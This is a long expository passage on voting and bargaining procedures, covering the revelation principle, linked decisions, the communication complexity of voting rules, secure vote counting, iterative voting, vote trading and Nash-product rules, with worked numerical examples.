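Suppose Ana and Ben own one asset each. Either asset alone is worth at most 10 to either of them, but the pair is worth at least 20 to each of them. They can auction the pair between themselves, with the higher bidder paying the lower bid. If both bid honestly, the price is at least 20, which is enough to give each of them 10 for their asset. Neither would do better by keeping their own asset, and they need no subsidy.

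The other favorable case, in which one party owns two substitutes, is more unusual. It requires that owning both assets can be worse than owning one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees. If the owner could discard an unwanted asset at no cost, Figueroa and Skreta's result would not hold.

### Reporting to a mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite can prove a result about every protocol, including ones that nobody has invented, because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any protocol, a mediator can produce the same outcomes by asking everyone for a confidential report, and honest reporting is then an equilibrium.

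The mediator works out what each person would have done in the original protocol and carries out the result. In the protocol with two prices, a seller with a cost of 0.3 would ask for 0.45. If she tells the mediator her true cost, he will ask for 0.45 on her behalf. If she claims a cost of 0.45 instead, he will ask for 0.55. If she could gain from this lie, she could also have gained by asking for 0.55 in the original protocol, so 0.45 would not have been her equilibrium price.

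Keeping preferences secret from everyone therefore does not in itself make better agreements possible. If no mediator who relies on honest reports can achieve an outcome, the parties cannot achieve it through secret proposals and counter-offers either. The same is true of strategic voting, since a mediator could cast each voter's equilibrium ballot for her.

However, it covers only behavior in equilibrium. Under Li and colleagues' tree protocol, Ana could sometimes gain by departing from the prescribed strategy, so a mediator who followed that strategy for her could not count on her to report honestly.

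The principle also depends on conditions that many negotiations don't meet:

- The parties trust the mediator to keep their reports confidential.
- The mediator is committed to using the reports only as announced. If Ben admits that he would accept Y2, the mediator must not use this to push him toward it.
- Reporting and calculating cost nothing. Nobody can list values for 2¹⁰⁰ packages, so a protocol that asks only for the preferences it needs may be the only practical choice.

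Honest reporting may also be just one of several equilibria, and the principle doesn't ensure that people will choose it. Ana and Ben may still have other reasons to keep their preferences secret, such as expecting to negotiate again.

### Linking many decisions

People who face many similar decisions can overcome much of the incentive problem without payments. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004; extended version of a paper published in 2007) proposes rationing what each person may claim.

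Suppose Ana and Ben face a yes/no decision on which each has a strong preference, worth 2, or a weak one, worth 1. Each is equally likely to want yes or no, and to want it strongly or weakly. Before they know their preferences, both would like a rule that settles disagreements in favor of whoever cares more. But with a single decision, each would always claim to care strongly, so they can do no better than vote and toss a coin if they disagree.

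With two unrelated decisions of this kind, each person can claim a strong preference on exactly one. Equivalently, each person gets three votes and must cast at least one on each decision. A person who cares more about one decision does best to report that honestly. A person who cares equally about both picks one at random.

Suppose they disagree on the first decision and Ana cares more about it, so she ought to win. The result depends on how much they care about the second:

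| Preferences on the second decision | Ana's claim on the first | Ben's claim on the first | Chance that Ben wins the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana weak, Ben strong | strong | weak | 0 |
| Both strong | random | weak | 1/4 |
| Both weak | strong | random | 1/4 |
| Ana strong, Ben weak | random | random | 1/2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the chance of the wrong result is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss. In the second row, for example, Ana claims a weak preference on the first decision half the time. Ben then matches her claim and wins half of the resulting coin tosses.

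With 100 such decisions, each person would have to claim a strong preference on exactly 50. Someone who has strong preferences on 54 has to understate four of them. She has no reason to understate a fifth so that she can overstate a weak preference, since that would shift her influence from a decision she cares about more to one she cares about less.

The same method works for bargaining. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, an item is equally likely to cost the seller 0 or 8, and equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the buyer. The intended price is halfway between cost and value. A seller with a cost of 0 would earn 3 on average by being honest, but 4.5 by claiming a cost of 8. If she has many items and must report a cost of 8 on exactly half of them, she does best to report it for the items that really cost her 8.

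In the version accepted for publication, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) prove that the efficiency loss per decision approaches zero in every equilibrium as the number of decisions grows. Their bound on the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions reduce it to a tenth. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the method for bargaining so that the loss shrinks exponentially. But *Inefficiencies on linking decisions* finds that voters cannot reach full efficiency with any finite number of decisions.

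The parties can even keep the right to walk away, as long as it applies to all the decisions together. A seller who happens to have high costs on almost every item may then refuse the entire deal, but this becomes very unlikely when there are many items.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) slightly overstated how truthful people would be. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give an example with three decisions and three types of preference, A, B and C, each of which a person must report once. Someone whose true types are A, A and B could tell only one lie by reporting A, C and B. But if reporting C would lead to a terrible result on the second decision, she will prefer to tell two lies by reporting A, B and C. They show that the share of lies still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows.

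Linking has a narrower meaning in these results than elsewhere in the subject. The decisions must be separate copies of the same problem, and a person's total utility must be the sum of her utilities from each decision. Ana and Ben's choice of venue and month does not qualify, because there are only two issues and Ana's favorite month depends on the venue.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, prove a limit on the errors for any finite number of decisions, and no method without payments can guarantee a better one. In an earlier version, *Linking Mechanisms*, they stress that choosing the correct quota requires precise knowledge of how often each preference occurs. If Ana cares strongly about 70% of the decisions but may say so on only 50%, she has to misreport her preferences on about a fifth of them, however many decisions there are.

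## Running a procedure without a central authority

The other difference Li and colleagues saw between their protocol and voting is that their protocol runs without a central authority. In an election, a central authority collects the ballots, works out the result and enforces it. Voters could collect the ballots and work out the result themselves, but this might take a lot of communication.

### How much voters have to send

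The *communication complexity* of a voting rule is the number of bits (yes/no answers) that voters must send in the worst case, using the most efficient method of questioning them. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, ranked eleven rules by this measure. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, argue that communication complexity matters more in practice than computing time, because communicating takes effort from voters while a machine does the computing.

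Ten yes/no issues give 1,024 packages, so a voter needs 10 bits to name one.

| Rule | Growth with the number of packages, *m* | Bits per voter for ten yes/no issues |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log *m* | 10 |
| Instant-runoff voting | (log *m*)² | at most about 70 on average |
| Bucklin | *m* | at most about 2,000 |
| Borda | *m* log *m* | at most about 10,000 |

A voter names one package under plurality, but she may have to rank all 1,024 under the Borda count. Under Bucklin's rule, she can first mark the packages in the top half of her list, using one bit per package. If a majority of voters marked the same package, she next marks those in her top quarter, and otherwise she marks those in her third quarter. Each question takes half as many bits as the one before, so her total stays below 2,048 bits.

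Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the package with the fewest votes, and only that package's supporters then have to name their favorite among those that remain. When *k* packages remain, the least popular has at most 1/*k* of the votes. Starting from 1,024 packages, the average voter therefore answers at most 1 + 1/1,024 + 1/1,023 + … + 1/3 ≈ 7 questions, and each answer takes up to 10 bits.

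Conitzer and Sandholm left open whether a better method exists for this rule. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that no method is better by more than a constant factor. Suppose two profiles lead to the same answers and therefore the same winner. If some voters have their rankings from the first profile and the rest have theirs from the second, the answers are still the same, and so is the winner. Two profiles must therefore lead to different answers if mixing them can change the winner. De Panafieu and colleagues construct a huge collection of profiles in which mixing any two can change the winner, so the voters must send enough bits to distinguish them all.

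Plurality and instant-runoff voting require little communication because they use only a small part of each ranking. Neither can elect Y1, because it is nobody's first choice. A CP-net for ten yes/no issues, each depending on at most one other, takes only about 50 bits, but it does not always determine the Borda winner. Li and colleagues' protocol averaged 18 rounds for ten issues, or fewer than 200 bits from each party.

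None of these figures depends on a central authority. If voters post their answers where everyone can read them, each voter can work out the winner herself.

### Stopping once the winner is certain

Voters rarely need to send as much information as in the worst case. In *Practical voting rules with partial information*, Kalech, Kraus and colleagues (2010) let voters name their options one at a time, from best to worst. A *possible winner* is an option that wins under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a *necessary winner* is one that wins under all of them. Endriss (2010) notes in *Information and Communication in Voting* that voters can stop reporting preferences as soon as every possible winner is a necessary winner.

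With the Borda count, Ana and Ben can stop after five of nine rounds:

| Round | Ana names | Ben names | Points Y1 is sure to get | Most points another package could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y3 | X1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | Y2 | Z1 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | Y1 | Y1 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | X2 | X2 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | X3 | Z2 | 12 | 11 |

After round 3, X1 could still win with 13 points if Ana ranked it fourth. After round 5, it can get at most 11, so the rest of the two lists can't change the winner. If the same two people had named the same packages under fallback bargaining, it would have ended in round 3.

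Kalech and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups choosing among 50 time slots for a meeting, and on Netflix users' ratings of 50 films. It reduced communication by 35% on average, with reductions ranging from 18% to 52% depending on the distribution of preferences and from 25% to 45% depending on group size. Small groups with similar preferences had the largest reductions. With 1,024 packages, however, each voter would still have to name about 500 even if the method halved communication.

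A shortcut saved up to 90%. After a few rounds, it draws up a shortlist of the options with the most guaranteed points and asks only about those. The options it chose usually scored close to the true winner, but it can miss a good compromise. In one of Kalech and colleagues' examples, three voters score three options from 1 to 10:

| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
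| a | 10 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| b | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| c | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

After one round, a and b are each guaranteed 12 points and c only 11. A shortlist of two would leave out c, although its full total is almost twice that of either a or b. Ana and Ben would lose Y1 in the same way if they drew up a shortlist of two after round 2.

### Improving the outcome through local deals

A group can also start with some outcome and improve it through a series of deals, without anyone calculating the best outcome. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) studies software agents that exchange goods. The possible allocations form a combinatorial domain in which each good is an issue and its owner is that issue's value.

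A deal can move any number of goods between any number of participants, who can also pay each other. They agree to it only if each of them gains once payments are counted. Endriss and colleagues give a simple proof of Sandholm's theorem that every sequence of such deals eventually ends at an allocation with the greatest total utility, measured in money.

1. If everyone who takes part gains, total utility rises, because the payments cancel out.
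2. If a change would raise total utility, payments can divide the gain so that everyone benefits. The change is therefore an acceptable deal.
3. There are finitely many allocations and the total rises with each deal, so the deals must end. They cannot end below the maximum, because moving directly to the best allocation would be another acceptable deal.

An early deal therefore never leads to a dead end, but the participants may need complicated deals later. Suppose Ana owns a desk, Ben owns a table, and neither has much room for a second piece of furniture.

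| Allocation | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the desk, Ben the table | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ana has the table, Ben the desk | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Ana has both | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben has both | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If Ben sold Ana the table first, she would gain 2 and he would lose 3, so no price would suit both. If Ana sold the desk first, Ben would gain 1 and she would lose 2, so again no price would work. Only a simultaneous swap would suit both, for example with Ana paying Ben 0.5.

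Endriss and colleagues prove that the same can happen with deals of any size. For any deal that cannot be split into independent deals between separate groups, there are utilities and a starting allocation for which that deal is the only way to reach the optimum. A protocol that limits how many goods or participants a deal may involve can therefore stop short of the optimum, even if each participant only distinguishes good bundles from bad ones.

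Simple deals are enough to maximize total utility when the goods are not linked. A bundle is then worth the sum of its parts, so total utility is the sum of what each good is worth to its owner. Whenever the total is below the maximum, some good is worth more to someone else, and its owner can sell it to them. If goods are linked only within clusters of at most *k*, deals involving up to *k* goods are enough.

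Without payments, the participants cannot always reach the greatest total value. If Ana owns a good that is worth 4 to her and 7 to Ben, she has no reason to give it away. Endriss and colleagues show that deals that benefit someone and harm nobody still lead to a Pareto-optimal allocation. The same reasoning applies to the venue example, but the result can depend on which deals the participants make. From X3, Ana and Ben could agree to move to Y1 or to Y2, and no further deal is possible from either.

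The theorem assumes that participants find every worthwhile deal and never lose one by bargaining too hard. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that private information can make this assumption unrealistic. The theorem also assumes that participants care only about the goods they hold themselves. But a venue and a month affect the whole group, so a deal between some members could harm the rest.

### Calculating the best outcome together

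Participants can calculate the best outcome by passing messages, instead of waiting for someone to notice a good deal. *M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) builds on the DPOP algorithm, which arranges linked issues in a tree. Issues in different branches have no direct links, so participants can work on the branches in parallel (*Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, 2014).

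The participants are arranged in a tree, and those at the ends of the branches begin. Each works out the most she can get for every value of the issue above hers and passes these numbers up. The next participant adds them to her own numbers and does the same. The participant at the top picks the best value for her issue, and the others then choose values for theirs in order, from the top down.

In an example by Petcu and colleagues, three participants care about a shared issue with values a, b and c, and each also cares about one other issue. The table shows the most each participant can get under each value of the shared issue.

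| Shared issue | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| b | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

Participants 2 and 3 each send three numbers to participant 1, who adds her own. Values b and c tie, and the group settles on c.

Participant 3 could get *a* by exaggerating how much she wants it, so M-DPOP charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. Without participant 1, the other two would choose *a* and get 11 instead of the 9 they get from *c*, so she pays 2. Without participant 2, the others would choose *b* and get 11 instead of 9, so she also pays 2. Participant 3 pays nothing because the others would choose *c* without her.

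Participants who do the calculations themselves can cheat in new ways, such as altering the numbers they pass on or trying to understate their own payment. M-DPOP therefore keeps each participant out of the calculation of her own payment. The others solve the problem again without her, and each tells a bank how much they lost because she took part. Petcu and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by departing from this algorithm as long as everyone else follows it.

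With 100 participants, the group must solve 101 problems, but it can reuse much of the work. In simulations of meeting scheduling in a large organization, participants could reuse up to 87% of the computation needed for the additional problems. In simulated auctions of bundles of goods, the reusable share fell from almost 100% with few bidders to about 20% when many bids overlapped. Messages become very long when a branch depends on many issues outside it.

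The payments are a more serious drawback. In the meeting problems, they cost participants as much as 35% of the total utility. The bank cannot return the money in equal shares, because everyone would then gain from making the others pay more.

The bank is the only central body in M-DPOP, but participants don't have a veto. Petcu and colleagues assume that it would be disastrous for everyone if participants acted on different decisions, so an unhappy participant has no reason to refuse the common decision. Each participant does at least as well as she would if the others decided without her. This guarantee is weaker than a veto, because she might prefer no agreement to what the others would choose.

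### Counting votes that nobody can see

DPOP's messages reveal parts of the participants' preferences. *Secure computation* allows a group to calculate a result from private numbers without revealing them to anyone. Brandt and Sandholm, in *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy*, apply this idea to voting, where secrecy helps protect voters from coercion.

A simple version is enough to add up Borda points. Suppose three committee members give a package 6, 2 and 5 points. Each member splits her points into three numbers, two of them random, so that the last two digits of their sum equal her points. She keeps one number and gives one to each of the others.

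| | For member 1 | For member 2 | For member 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (6 points) | 41 | 87 | 78 | 06 |
| Member 2 (2 points) | 15 | 60 | 27 | 02 |
| Member 3 (5 points) | 93 | 8 | 4 | 05 |
| Sum each member announces | 49 | 55 | 09 | 13 |

Each member adds the numbers she holds and announces the last two digits. The announced sums give the correct total of 13 points. Member 1 has seen only 15 and 93 from the others, and she cannot work out their points from these numbers and the announced sums. More computing power would not help her, which is what "unconditional" privacy means.

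This version would not help Ana and Ben, because Ana could subtract her own points from each total and work out Ben's whole ranking. They would need a more complex method that reveals only the winner.

A member could also cheat by giving her favorite package 50 points, so a practical system has to check that hidden ballots are valid. She could stop the count by refusing to announce her sum. If she speaks last, she can work out the total before deciding whether to reveal it. Other ways of splitting the points let a majority finish without her, but that majority could also combine its numbers to read her ballot.

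Petcu and colleagues cite a broader 2005 result by Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski that a group can carry out any centralized mechanism without a trusted center if it has devices such as ballot boxes and a connection between every two participants. In theory, participants can replace the mediator in the revelation principle. But secrecy does not remove Ben's incentive to misreport his ranking.

### Imposing a bargaining solution

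An arbitrator can also run a negotiation centrally by asking Ana and Ben for their utilities, calculating Nash's solution and imposing it, although they can reach the same solution themselves by following Zeuthen's rule. Central control therefore does not by itself distinguish voting from bargaining. Whether the result is binding matters more. Ana and Ben can refuse a Borda winner unless they have agreed to accept it, but they cannot refuse Nash's solution once they have agreed to binding arbitration.

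## Procedures that combine voting and bargaining

Ana and Ben could let a mediator write the proposals and vote on each one. They would still be bargaining, since both have to accept, but neither would make an offer. In other procedures that combine voting and bargaining, legislators trade votes before a ballot, committees vote on a division that one member proposes, or a group applies Nash's formula to its ballots to choose an outcome.

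### Voting on a mediator's drafts

In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Klein, Faratin and colleagues simulated two parties negotiating a contract with 100 possible clauses. A mediator starts with a random draft, and each party votes to accept or reject it. The mediator then changes one random clause in the last draft that both accepted, and they vote again. The clauses are linked because each pair raises or lowers a party's utility when both are in the contract.

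If the clauses are independent, this procedure works well even with stubborn parties, who accept a draft only if they prefer it to the last one both accepted. Such parties reach 98% of the greatest possible total utility on average, but only about 87% when the clauses are linked.

In the venue example, suppose the current draft is X2. Ana rejects a change to X1, X3 or Z2, and Ben rejects a change to Y2. No single change suits both, so they are stuck at X2, although both prefer Y1. They could reach Y1 in two steps if Ben accepted Y2 and Ana then accepted Y1, which she likes slightly less than Y2. But if Ana refuses the second step, Ben is left with Y2, which he likes less than X2.

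The table gives the results in Borda points when a flexible party accepts one change for the worse and the mediator proposes the most helpful changes. It also gives the results of Klein and colleagues, whose flexible parties accept some worse drafts early on, especially if the loss is small, and become stubborn over time. These results are percentages of the utility each party would get from its best contract.

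| Who is flexible | Ana and Ben agree on | Points for Ana and Ben | Parties 1 and 2 in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | X2 | 5 and 5 | 73% and 74% |
| Only Ana, or party 1 | X1 | 3 and 8 | 51% and 99% |
| Only Ben, or party 2 | Y2 | 7 and 3 | 99% and 51% |
| Both | Y1 | 6 and 6 | 84% and 84% |

Each party does better by being stubborn, whatever the other does, but if both are stubborn, both do worse than if both had been flexible. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Starting out flexible and turning stubborn if the other party is stubborn only reduces the problem, because it takes several hundred proposals to recognize a stubborn party, and the first 100 settle about half of the final total utility.

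Klein and colleagues solve this by making the mediator flexible instead. The parties can stay stubborn, but the mediator sometimes builds on a draft they rejected, though less often as time goes on. Each party also marks its votes as strong or weak, and a strong acceptance overrides a weak rejection. When the parties vote honestly, they reach about 99% of the greatest possible total.

This gives the parties a reason to exaggerate. A party that calls all its votes strong gets 93%, while an honest opponent gets 66%. Limiting the number of strong votes doesn't help, because a low limit loses useful information and a high one lets an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end. Klein and colleagues instead had the mediator count how often it adopted a draft over each party's objection, and never let the two counts differ by more than three.

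| | Against an honest party | Against an exaggerator |
|---|---|---|
| An honest party gets | 84% | 81% |
| An exaggerator gets | 78% | 79% |

Each party can win only a limited number of disputes, so it now benefits from being honest, much as in Jackson and Sonnenschein's linked decisions. But the evidence comes from simulations that tested only a few kinds of exaggeration, and a more sophisticated lie might still benefit a party.

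The mediator has also become partly an arbitrator, since it can adopt a draft that one party rejects. The simulated parties could not refuse the final contract.

### Voting again after seeing the result

Bowman, Hodge and Yu (2014), in *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem*, propose letting voters in a referendum see the results and revise their ballots before the outcome becomes final. A revised ballot is a little like a counter-offer, except that no one has to accept it.

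In the first round, the town of 101 voters approves both the pool and the tennis court by 51 to 50, the outcome that 100 of them like least. If one voter who wanted only the pool withdraws her support for it, the pool fails and the town builds only the court, her second choice. No voter can then get a result she prefers by changing one vote. If a voter who wanted only the court withdraws her support for it first, the town builds only the pool. But if all 100 revise their ballots at once, each group drops its own project and the town builds neither.

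Even when voters take turns, they may never settle. Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, give an example with three voters and two issues, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Voter 1: 01, 11, 10, 00
- Voter 2: 00, 01, 11, 10
- Voter 3: 10, 11, 00, 01

Each starts by voting for her favorite package, and may then change her vote on one issue at a time.

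| Who changes her vote | Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (first round) | 01, 00, 10 | 00 |
| Voter 1 | 11, 00, 10 | 10 |
| Voter 2 | 11, 01, 10 | 11 |
| Voter 1 | 01, 01, 10 | 01 |
| Voter 2 | 01, 00, 10 | 00 |

The voters are back where they started, and at each step only the voter who changed her vote could have gained by doing so. They pass through package 11, which nobody ranks last and which fallback bargaining would select. If every change needed everyone's consent, they would stay at 11, because any other package is worse for at least one of them. Under majority voting, however, voter 1 can move the outcome away from 11 without voter 3's consent.

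Kavner and colleagues prove that voting on yes/no issues settles if all voters meet Lang and Xia's condition for the same order of issues. Votes on the first issue eventually stop changing, then votes on the second, and so on. No shared order works in the example, because voter 1 needs to know the result on the second issue before voting on the first, and voter 2 needs the reverse. A similar guarantee holds for voters who know more about the issue on which they are changing their vote than about the others, but neither guarantee extends to issues with three or more values.

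Uncertainty about the count can prevent cycles. Suppose voters think the reported totals could be off by a vote or more, and change a vote only if doing so might help them and cannot hurt them. A voter who is unsure whether the court will pass often can't tell whether she wants the pool, so she doesn't change her vote on the pool. In simulations with 7 to 19 voters, random rankings and up to five issues, cycles were common when voters knew the exact count. With uncertainty, only five of the many thousands of simulated elections cycled. Revising ballots also raised the average Borda score of the outcome, although greater uncertainty reduced the gain.

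In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory with 147 participants, who voted on two issues at a time and knew only their own payoffs. Among those who had to choose between an optimistic and a pessimistic vote, 63% to 82% chose the optimistic one, depending on the election. This supports Lacy and Niou's assumption about how people vote on linked issues, though some participants may have voted for each part of their favorite package without thinking about the other issue.

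In five of the elections, groups kept voting until the same outcome had come up three times in a row, or for twelve rounds at most. The average payoff rose between the first and last rounds in four elections and stayed the same in the fifth. The effect on Condorcet winners was less encouraging:

| Election | Groups electing the Condorcet winner in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
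| 5 | 35% | 49% |
| 6 | 24% | 24% |
| 7 | 52% | 29% |
| 8 | 29% | 18% |

The groups were apparently better at escaping bad outcomes than at finding the best one. Grandi and colleagues chose elections in which the first vote was likely to go wrong, so revising ballots may help less in ordinary elections.

### Trading votes

In *vote trading*, or logrolling, voters bargain over how they will vote and then decide each issue by majority as usual. A legislator might vote for a colleague's bridge in return for the colleague's vote for her school.

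*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that such trades can leave everyone worse off, even though both traders gain from each one. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces an example with three voters and six proposals. Each number is a voter's gain or loss if a proposal passes.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
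| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trades, every proposal passes by 2 to 1 and each voter gets 2. If voter 2 trades her vote on A for voter 3's vote on B, both proposals fail, and each of the two avoids a loss of 4 but gives up a gain of 2. The other pairs can make similar trades.

| Traders | Proposals they defeat | Voter 1 has | Voter 2 has | Voter 3 has |
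|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no trade yet) | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | A and B | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | C and D | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | E and F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves each trader 2 better off and the third voter 6 worse off. Every voter makes two trades and is harmed by the one between the other two, so everyone ends up 2 worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can also occur when proposals need unanimous support, so the power to veto proposals evidently doesn't give voters the power to veto other people's trades.

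All three voters could agree to return to the original allocation of votes, but they would then be tempted to make the same trades again. Riker and Brams suspected that allowing larger groups to trade would keep trading from ever settling. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, prove that trading can always reach a stable allocation, from which no group wants to trade further. Their theorem covers yes/no issues and any number of voters with separable preferences. If every worthwhile trade has some chance of happening, the voters will eventually reach a stable allocation.

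The manuscript version, Casella and Palfrey (2018), explains the idea with a score for each voter, the sum of her votes weighted by how much she cares about each proposal. In every trade in Riker and Brams's example, each trader gives up a vote on a proposal worth 2 to her for a vote on one worth 4, so the traders' scores rise. Votes are limited, so the scores cannot rise forever. More complicated trades can lower a trader's score, and most of the proof deals with these trades.

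When groups of any size may trade, a stable outcome is also Pareto-optimal, because otherwise all the voters together would make another trade. But Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. After their first trade, voters 2 and 3 could trade again and defeat C and F. They would then have 5 each, and voter 1 would have −8, the worst possible result for her. According to Casella and Macé, this outcome is stable.

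The same can happen to the three voters who got 110 although they all preferred 001. If voters 2 and 3 trade with each other before all three agree on 001, they can get 000, which they both prefer to 001 but voter 1 ranks last. Voter 1 then has nothing to offer that would persuade them to undo the trade.

Trading doesn't reliably produce the Condorcet winner either. By Kadane's result, the Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the outcome before any trades, so trading can only lead away from it or back to it. Casella and Palfrey prove that trading leads to the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if there are only three voters or two issues, but not in general.

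Casella and Macé report that in laboratory experiments, more than two thirds of the vote allocations at which people stopped trading were stable. Participants also tended to collect votes on the proposals that mattered most to them, as the theory predicts. Many of their trades changed no outcome, perhaps because people were building up a reserve of votes in case of later trades. The theory leaves out this motive because it assumes that voters look only at the immediate result. Looking further ahead is not clearly better, since in one model of farsighted voters there may be no way to reach a stable allocation.

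### Bargaining for a majority

Voters 2 and 3 can ignore voter 1 because two votes out of three are enough. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, study how much the proposer gains from not needing every vote. In their model, a legislature has to divide a fixed sum of money. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the members vote on it. If it fails, a new round begins.

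Suppose three members lose almost nothing by waiting. Each is equally likely to make the next proposal, so each expects about a third of the money if the current proposal fails. The proposer therefore has to offer a third to each member whose vote she needs. Under majority rule she needs one other member's vote, so she keeps two thirds and the remaining member gets nothing. Under unanimity she needs both other members' votes and keeps a third.

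With *n* members, a quota of *q* votes and a discount factor δ, the proposer keeps

1 − δ(*q* − 1)/*n*.

For 101 very patient members, this gives:

| Votes needed | Proposer's share | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (majority) | 50.5% | 50 |
| 68 (two thirds) | 33.7% | 33 |
| 101 (unanimity) | 1% | 0 |

The same procedure can thus resemble bargaining or voting, depending on the quota. If the quota is 101 votes, every member has a veto, as in an ordinary negotiation, but if it is 51, a majority can impose a division on everyone else, as in an election. The quota here determines how many people the proposer can leave out, as well as which compromise wins, which was its only effect in fallback bargaining and Bucklin's rule.

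A simple majority vote among all possible divisions would not produce a winner, because every division loses to another that takes money from one member and shares it among the rest. Baron and Ferejohn's protocol produces a result because members can vote only on the current proposal and must wait for another. The result depends on luck, since a different proposer would have kept the large share and might have left out different members.

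These shares depend on members treating each round as a fresh start, without rewarding or punishing earlier behavior. Baron and Ferejohn show that if members can reward or punish it, any division can be an equilibrium outcome when there are at least five sufficiently patient members. The model also involves only money. In a decision about linked issues, a proposer may not be able to win a vote with a small change to the package.

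### Nash's formula as a voting rule

A group that wants to protect minorities without giving everyone a veto can choose the package that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah study this rule for groups that decide several issues at once in *Fair Public Decision Making* (2017). The rule applies Nash's formula to ballots and assigns a voter a utility of 0 if the outcome gives her nothing she wants.

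Suppose three voters decide three issues. Voters 1 and 2 always agree, voter 3 always disagrees with them, and each issue is worth 1 point to each voter.

| Issues that go voter 3's way | Points for voters 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Majority voting on each issue gives voter 3 nothing, and so does maximizing the sum. Maximizing the product gives her one issue out of three, in proportion to her share of the electorate. If 60 voters disagreed with 40 on ten such issues, maximizing the product would give the smaller group four. If voter 3 cared more about one issue than the others, and the other two voters still cared equally about all three, she would get that issue.

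Conitzer and colleagues want each of *n* voters to get at least 1/*n* of the utility she would have if she decided every issue herself. This is impossible when two voters disagree about the only issue, since one of them gets nothing. They prove that under the product rule, any voter who falls short would reach her share if one more issue went her way. The proof assumes that a voter's utility is the sum of what she gets from each issue. The rule can also be used with linked issues, but voters then have to value whole packages.

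The rule also rewards voters for hiding what they like. Suppose all three voters also agree on two other issues. If everyone votes honestly, voter 3 gets 2 points from these shared issues, and the product is largest (5 × 5 × 2 = 50) when she loses all three disputed issues. If she pretends not to care about the shared issues, she looks worse off than she is, and the product is largest (3 × 3 × 2 = 18) when she wins two of the disputed issues. The group still settles the shared issues as she wants, so her lie raises her true utility from 2 to 4.

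Although the formula comes from bargaining, voter 3 has no veto here. She may prefer to leave the group even if she gets her one issue in three, and the rule does not take into account what would happen if she left.

### Bargaining over chances

A group with only one disputed issue has nothing to share out unless it is willing to leave the decision partly to chance. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) propose two methods that use chance in this way in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. In the first, the *Nash Lottery*, voters rate every option. The rule then picks the lottery that maximizes the product of the voters' expected ratings, and the group draws the winner from it. They describe this as automatic bargaining.

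Suppose two voters want yes, one wants no, and the chance of yes is *p*. The product of the three voters' chances of getting their way is *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 2/3, so maximizing the product gives the minority its way a third of the time.

The method can also choose a winner with certainty. Suppose an electorate has three factions of 55%, 25% and 20%, each with a favorite that the others dislike. With no other options, each favorite wins with a probability equal to its faction's share. If there is also a compromise that the first two factions like almost as much as their favorites, it wins with a probability of 80%, and the third faction's favorite wins otherwise. If there is a further option that all three factions like nearly as much as their favorites, that option is certain to win. Under majority rule, the largest faction could get its favorite every time, even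 with both compromises available.

If Ana and Ben rate the nine packages with their Borda points, the Nash Lottery gives Y1 a probability of 100%, so they would not need a lottery either.

Heitzig and Simmons point out several drawbacks of this method. Voters can't easily check the count because it requires numerical optimization. Raising one option's rating can increase another option's chance of winning, and the method often uses more randomness than necessary. Their second method, *MaxParC*, avoids these problems by letting voters make conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 40 promises to approve it if fewer than 40% of voters don't.

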